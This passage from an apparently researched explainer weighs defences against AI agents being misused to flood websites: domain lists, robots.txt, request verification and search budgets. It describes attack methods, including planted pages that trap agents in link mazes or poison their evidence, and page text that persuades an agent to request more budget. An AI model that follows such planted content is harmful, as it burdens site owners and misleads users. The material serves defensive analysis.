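Anthropic lets developers list either allowed or blocked domains, and each entry also covers the domain's subdomains. If a website owner complains, the operator can use a block-list to stop all fetches from that site without affecting others. The museum would need two entries, one for each domain name.

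Redirects can defeat both kinds of list. As OpenAI notes, many legitimate websites forward visitors elsewhere, so if the fetcher checks only the first domain, a redirect can take the agent to a destination the attacker chose. The fetcher has to check every redirect before following it.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits web browsing to cached content, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. It also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads. A page can still mislead the model, but the model can't respond by browsing the victim's live website.

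The protection has exceptions. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and that some workspaces may keep connected apps available. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat.

OpenAI built Lockdown Mode to prevent data theft and considers it unnecessary for most users. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it is available on free and paid plans, but an attacker who sends the requests won't turn it on. The setting can therefore stop one user's agent from contributing to a flood of requests, but it is unlikely to stop the flood.

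### Do fetchers obey robots.txt?

Website owners have no control over any of these settings. They can state their wishes in robots.txt, but companies disagree about whether the file applies when a user asks for a page:

| Fetcher | Company's policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google's user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore it |
| Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
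| Claude-User | Follows it |

OpenAI and Google both say robots.txt may not apply to these fetches because a user requested them. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* compares their policies with those of Perplexity and Anthropic. An earlier article there stated that ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt, but OpenAI's documentation is the better source. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI had removed wording that suggested compliance.

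TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, examined web traffic from the first half of 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly disallowed it in robots.txt. TollBit counted every such visit as a bypass, even if the AI company had never promised to follow robots.txt.

A fetcher can obey robots.txt and still flood a site, because the file mainly controls which pages a fetcher may open, not how many at once. Anthropic also supports Crawl-delay, a nonstandard robots.txt line that specifies a pause between requests. A ten-second delay would limit the company to 8,640 requests a day, but only if all its machines shared it.

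### Checking who sent a request

A website can enforce its own limit instead, but it has to decide which requests to count together. If a fetcher uses 200 network addresses and the site allows one request per second from each, the fetcher can still send 200 per second. A single limit for the company that runs the fetcher would avoid this, but the site first has to identify which requests come from that company.

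The name in a request doesn't prove who sent it, because any program can send any name. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* describes scanners that looked for passwords and access keys between July 28 and August 23, 2026, using six crawler names belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. The name they used for Anthropic's training crawler matched the real one exactly. Another name, Google-Extended, appeared in 263,849 sessions, although no real Google crawler sends it.

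The requests under the six names came from 824 network addresses in 795 separate blocks, so website owners couldn't stop them by blocking one network. But the companies publish their crawlers' addresses, and none of the 824 was on those lists. GreyNoise therefore recommends checking whether a request that uses a crawler's name comes from an address on the corresponding list, and updating the lists regularly. An old list can miss new fetchers. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* explains that Google put the addresses of Google-Agent, introduced in March 2026, in a separate file.

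Cryptographic signatures could make these lists less important. With Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the fetcher signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key. An impostor that copies the fetcher's name can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. Google added instructions for websites in May 2026, when some of its fetchers were starting to use the method, which it described as experimental.

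Both methods let a website reliably count a company's requests together and know whom to contact, but neither can recognize an amplification attack. When an attacker gets ChatGPT to fetch a page, the request comes from OpenAI, so it would pass the address check and could carry a valid signature.

Some agents don't identify themselves. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a personal agent that visited a telecom company's sites while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, it was making 19,000 to 32,000 requests a day. The security firm Cequence noticed it because nearly all of its traffic switched to a new browser version within about 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks to switch. The agent averaged less than one request every two seconds, which is not a flood, but a limit for identified agents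 would have missed it.

### What blocking costs

A website owner under attack may prefer to block AI fetchers altogether. If the requests carry a forged name, blocking that name also turns away the real assistant, and the attacker can switch to another name. In one week in October 2026, a marketplace's sign-in page received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent from visitors trying stolen passwords. Every attempt returned an error. According to Pogorelec, there were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

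Most of the genuine visits were harmless. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products. Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behavior and saving extra checks for sensitive actions such as payments. This approach works well against password theft but less well against amplification, because a flood of requests can consist entirely of page reads.

A site that blocks a fetcher completely also loses the people who would have used the site through an assistant. Blocking Claude-User, for example, may make the site less visible in Claude users' searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*. A site that blocks ChatGPT-User can still allow the OpenAI crawler that determines whether it appears in ChatGPT's search results.

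Some owners may accept the loss, especially if assistants use their articles without showing their ads. Search Engine Journal reported that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would by default block training and agent crawlers, but not search crawlers, on new domains' pages that carry ads. That default makes sense for a publisher that depends on ads, but much less for a shop that wants assistants to recommend its products.

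A rate limit is usually a better first response than a block, although it also turns away real users during an attack. Suppose a site receives 95 hostile and five genuine requests per second from the same AI company, and admits ten at random. On average, one genuine request gets through every two seconds. The limit keeps the site running for its other visitors, and all five genuine requests per second get through again once the attack ends, whereas a block would refuse them until the owner removed it.

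The AI company can do better because it can trace the 95 hostile requests to particular accounts or planted pages, stop them, and let the other five through.

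## What do tight limits cost ordinary research tasks?

A tight limit will also stop some honest work, because it applies equally to an agent lost in a maze of links and one working on a hard question. How much it stops depends on how many searches and page fetches honest work normally takes.

### How much work is normal

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 120 questions about consumer products. Some of the searchable pages promoted brands invented for the study. The agents averaged between 5.4 and 11.8 searches and page fetches per question.

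Harder questions take more searches. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent averaged 9 searches per question on one test and 44 on BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs difficult questions with a fixed collection of web pages. The choice of agent matters about as much. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026), the averages for seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus ranged from 14 to 78 searches.

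The agent in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) took 151 steps on average to reach 48.6% accuracy on BrowseComp, a similar test on the live web. At its usual 3.5 tool calls per step, that would be more than 500 calls per question. A limit of 20 calls would hardly affect most of the shopping questions but would make this kind of research impossible.

### Checking sources takes extra work

Bi and colleagues also tried a prompt that urged the agents to be cautious. It added an average of 1.8 calls per question, an increase of about a fifth, with a range of 0.7 to 3.3 depending on the model. Token use rose by about a quarter.

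The extra calls helped some agents more than others. With Kimi K3, 1.9 more calls lowered the share of exposed runs that recommended an invented brand from 37.5% to 10.9% when the planted pages simply asserted the brand's merits. GPT-5.6 Sol made 3.1 more calls, but its share stayed at 33.3%. Across all ten agents, the prompt raised the share of runs that obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%, so much of the added searching was apparently about other things.

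An attacker can exploit the same caution with pages like the parish registers in the apple example. An operator would have to allow 15 calls instead of 12 to leave room for GPT-5.6 Sol's average amount of checking, and an attacker could use up the three extra calls too.

More searching doesn't always protect against false pages either. In *EcoGEO* (2026), an attacker planted a coordinated set of pages about a product. The agent recommended the product in 55.4% of shopping tasks when limited to three searches and three fetches, and in 76.9% when limited to seven of each, probably because it came across more of the attacker's pages. Extra searches help only if they lead to sources that the attacker doesn't control.

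A false page can also shorten a run. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one page with a direct but wrong answer to a collection of truthful records. GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and its accuracy from 82% to 16%. An operator who watches only for unusually long runs would miss this attack.

### Where more searches stop helping

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the limits for agents that search the web or repair software. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AnySearch, a small model that adapts to different search limits. The table combines results from both papers with those of Qian and colleagues.

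| Agent and task | What the limit counts | Share of tasks solved at each limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard web questions | Searches, with an equal limit on fetches | 10: 10.3%; 30: 10.5%; 50: 12.4%; 100: 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same questions | Searches, with an equal limit on fetches | 30: 9.0%; 50: 9.7%; 100: 10.0% |
| Qian and colleagues' ordinary agent, BrowseComp-Plus | Model decisions, each with one or more searches | 10: 39.1%; 20 to 50: never higher than 39.1% |
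| AnySearch, questions that combine several facts | Searches | 5: about 40%; 8: about 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, software repairs | Commands | 50: 36.8%; 60: 53.2%; 70: 63.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from higher limits because it usually stopped by itself. It averaged 14 searches whether the limit was 30, 50 or 100, and fewer than 1% of questions reached the limit of 50. The software agent averaged 46 commands under a limit of 50, so most tasks probably reached the limit or came close. The same limit can therefore severely harm some tasks while barely affecting others.

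Qian and colleagues' ordinary agent did no better with 50 decisions than with 10, although its final model call grew from 31,700 tokens to 141,600. At Claude Fable 5.2's uncached price, that call would cost about $1.13 instead of $0.25. The test had only 128 questions, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance, but the increase in tokens is too large to be. An agent that could write short programs to sort and reuse its search results benefited from a higher limit. With 30 or more decisions, its accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's.

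Sometimes raising the limit improves accuracy only up to a point. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that looks up linked facts in a database. With ten calls, the agent ran out before answering 62 of 148 questions, and with 30 calls it ran out on three. Accuracy rose sharply up to 30 calls and then stayed level. The agent needed about 11 turns on average, so the sufficient limit was nearly three times its normal use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 searches were about three and a half times normal use.

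That margin allows for the few legitimate questions that need it, but an attacker can use all of it every time. A limit of three times normal use would hardly limit LoopTrap, whose texts made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average.

When an agent searches more than usual, it also often still gets the answer wrong. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test about Korean topics, most models searched more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 calls lowered one model's accuracy by one point and raised another's by four.

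### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that doesn't know its limit may use nine of its ten searches exploring and have one left to check the answer. Liu and colleagues showed agents their remaining searches and fetches after every tool reply. They advised the agents to run several broad queries while most of the budget remained and one focused query when it ran low.

With a limit of ten, the display raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the model achieved without it at a limit of 100, and with 8.5 searches per question instead of 14.2. For an operator who wants a tight limit, this is the easiest improvement to add from any of these studies, since it needs only a few lines of text and no training.

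Sun and colleagues trained the habit into the model instead. They first displayed the remaining budget every turn, then removed the display and gave only the total at the start. Correct answers earned a higher reward if they took fewer searches, but this incentive was weaker for hard questions so that the model wouldn't give up on them too soon. Training covered limits of one to five searches, but accuracy kept rising as the limit increased to eight.

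However, knowing the budget can make an agent spend more. A more elaborate version of Liu and colleagues' system kept starting new attempts until the budget ran out. It answered 24.6% of questions correctly, about twice as many as the ordinary agent, but made 87 searches and 14 fetches per question and cost about $1.10, compared with $0.10 for the ordinary agent. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it answered 18.7% correctly.

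Developers sometimes push agents to keep working because this can improve accuracy. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), GLM-4.5 more than doubled its tool use after one such push, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. LoopTrap's texts put much the same pressure on agents from a web page, so a model that responds well to a developer's push may also be easier to exploit.

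### Setting budgets by task type

Separate limits for easy and hard tasks reduce the number of extra searches an attacker can cause. Suppose an operator sets each limit at three times Qian and colleagues' average, which is 9 searches for a simple lookup and 44 for a research task. The limits are then 27 and 132. A page that keeps a lookup running until just before its limit adds at most 18 searches. If both types of task shared the higher limit, it could add 123.

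The software has to choose the type from the user's request before the agent reads any pages, so that text on a page can't be used to get a larger budget. A malicious user can still label every question as research, so this method works better against hostile pages than against hostile users.

A legitimate task that needs 300 pages doesn't fit either budget. The operator could offer a third budget that the user has to select, as people already do when they choose a deep research product. Letting the model estimate the budget would be less reliable. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to predict how much budget they still needed in four kinds of tasks. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated it more often than they overestimated it.

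### Asking the user

When an agent reaches its page limit, the software can ask the user whether to continue. If the limit starts at 50 pages and doubles with each approval, a 300-page task needs three approvals, at 50, 100 and 200 pages. If each approval adds 50 pages instead, the task needs five. An agent left running unattended would stop at its limit and wait for approval.

A model left to raise the question itself would often do so too late. In failed runs, the models Lin and colleagues tested still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. They usually recognized the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping runs when the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. On search tasks, though, three of the five models never correctly predicted a failure. Those runs lasted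 only two to four turns on average, so the models had little time to notice.

An attacker who stays below 50 pages never triggers the request for approval. An attacker who exceeds 50 may still get approval, because the model would draw on the attacker's text to explain why it needs more pages, and "four registers still contain corrections" sounds like a good reason. The software should therefore show its own figures, such as "50 pages read, 44 from one website, $0.80 spent". A fixed maximum is still needed for malicious users, who would approve everything, and for automated jobs, which have nobody to ask.

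### Releasing more budget for new information

Soudani and colleagues found that agents often kept searching long after they had what they needed. In one run, the answer was available after eight rounds, but the agent took 23. As runs went on, searches returned more and more documents the agent had already seen.

The added controller is a second language model that reviews each of the agent's steps. It checks how many of the retrieved documents are new, how much of the question the agent has covered, and how far the latest query differs from the previous one and from the question. It then lets the agent continue, suggests a different search, or instructs it to answer.

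| Agent | Searches without and with the controller | Accuracy without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9% → 47.9% |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8% → 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 → 36.8 | 32.0% → 34.9% |
| CPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7% → 12.0% |

These are four of the seven agents. Across all seven, the controller saved 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by three points on average. CPM-Report tended to stop too early, so the controller made it search more.

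This is the best of the four methods for a legitimate task that needs hundreds of pages, because the agent can continue as long as it finds something new. It is also the easiest for an attacker to defeat, because a maze keeps supplying new pages just as a parish register does. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule in training that stops the search after several low-value results in a row. An attacker could get around such a rule by making one page in every few look useful.

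The controller could instead rely mainly on how much of the question the agent has answered, which endless new pages don't necessarily change. But when Soudani and colleagues removed the check for new documents, GLM-4.7 made only 14.7 searches and its accuracy fell from 34.9% to 26.9%. The controller could also count new information only when a second website confirms it. This would stop a simple maze, but Luo and colleagues found that planted content on several sites could bypass their own source-tracking defense.

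### Comparing a run with normal ones

An operator can also flag runs that use far more searches than usual for the same agent and type of task. A single baseline for all tasks could miss many attacks. If LoopTrap's average factor applied to searches, an attack on one of Qian and colleagues' easier questions would raise the number of searches from 9 to about 33. The same agent normally needs 44 for a hard question.

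Even with the right baseline, the page count from a single run is weak evidence of whether an attack is happening. If the alarm goes off at three times the normal number of pages, an attacker can stay at two and a half times. A legitimate task that needs 300 pages would set it off every time, so the alarm should lead to a review or a question to the user before it ends any work.

The comparison is more useful across many runs. Suppose lookups normally take 9 searches, but the 200 runs that opened a particular page averaged 22. No run exceeded its limit of 27, but the high average is a reason to suspect the page. The operator can then check whether the page is hostile or just comes up in harder questions, and block it if necessary. A single large research task wouldn't stand out like this, because no other runs would share its pattern.
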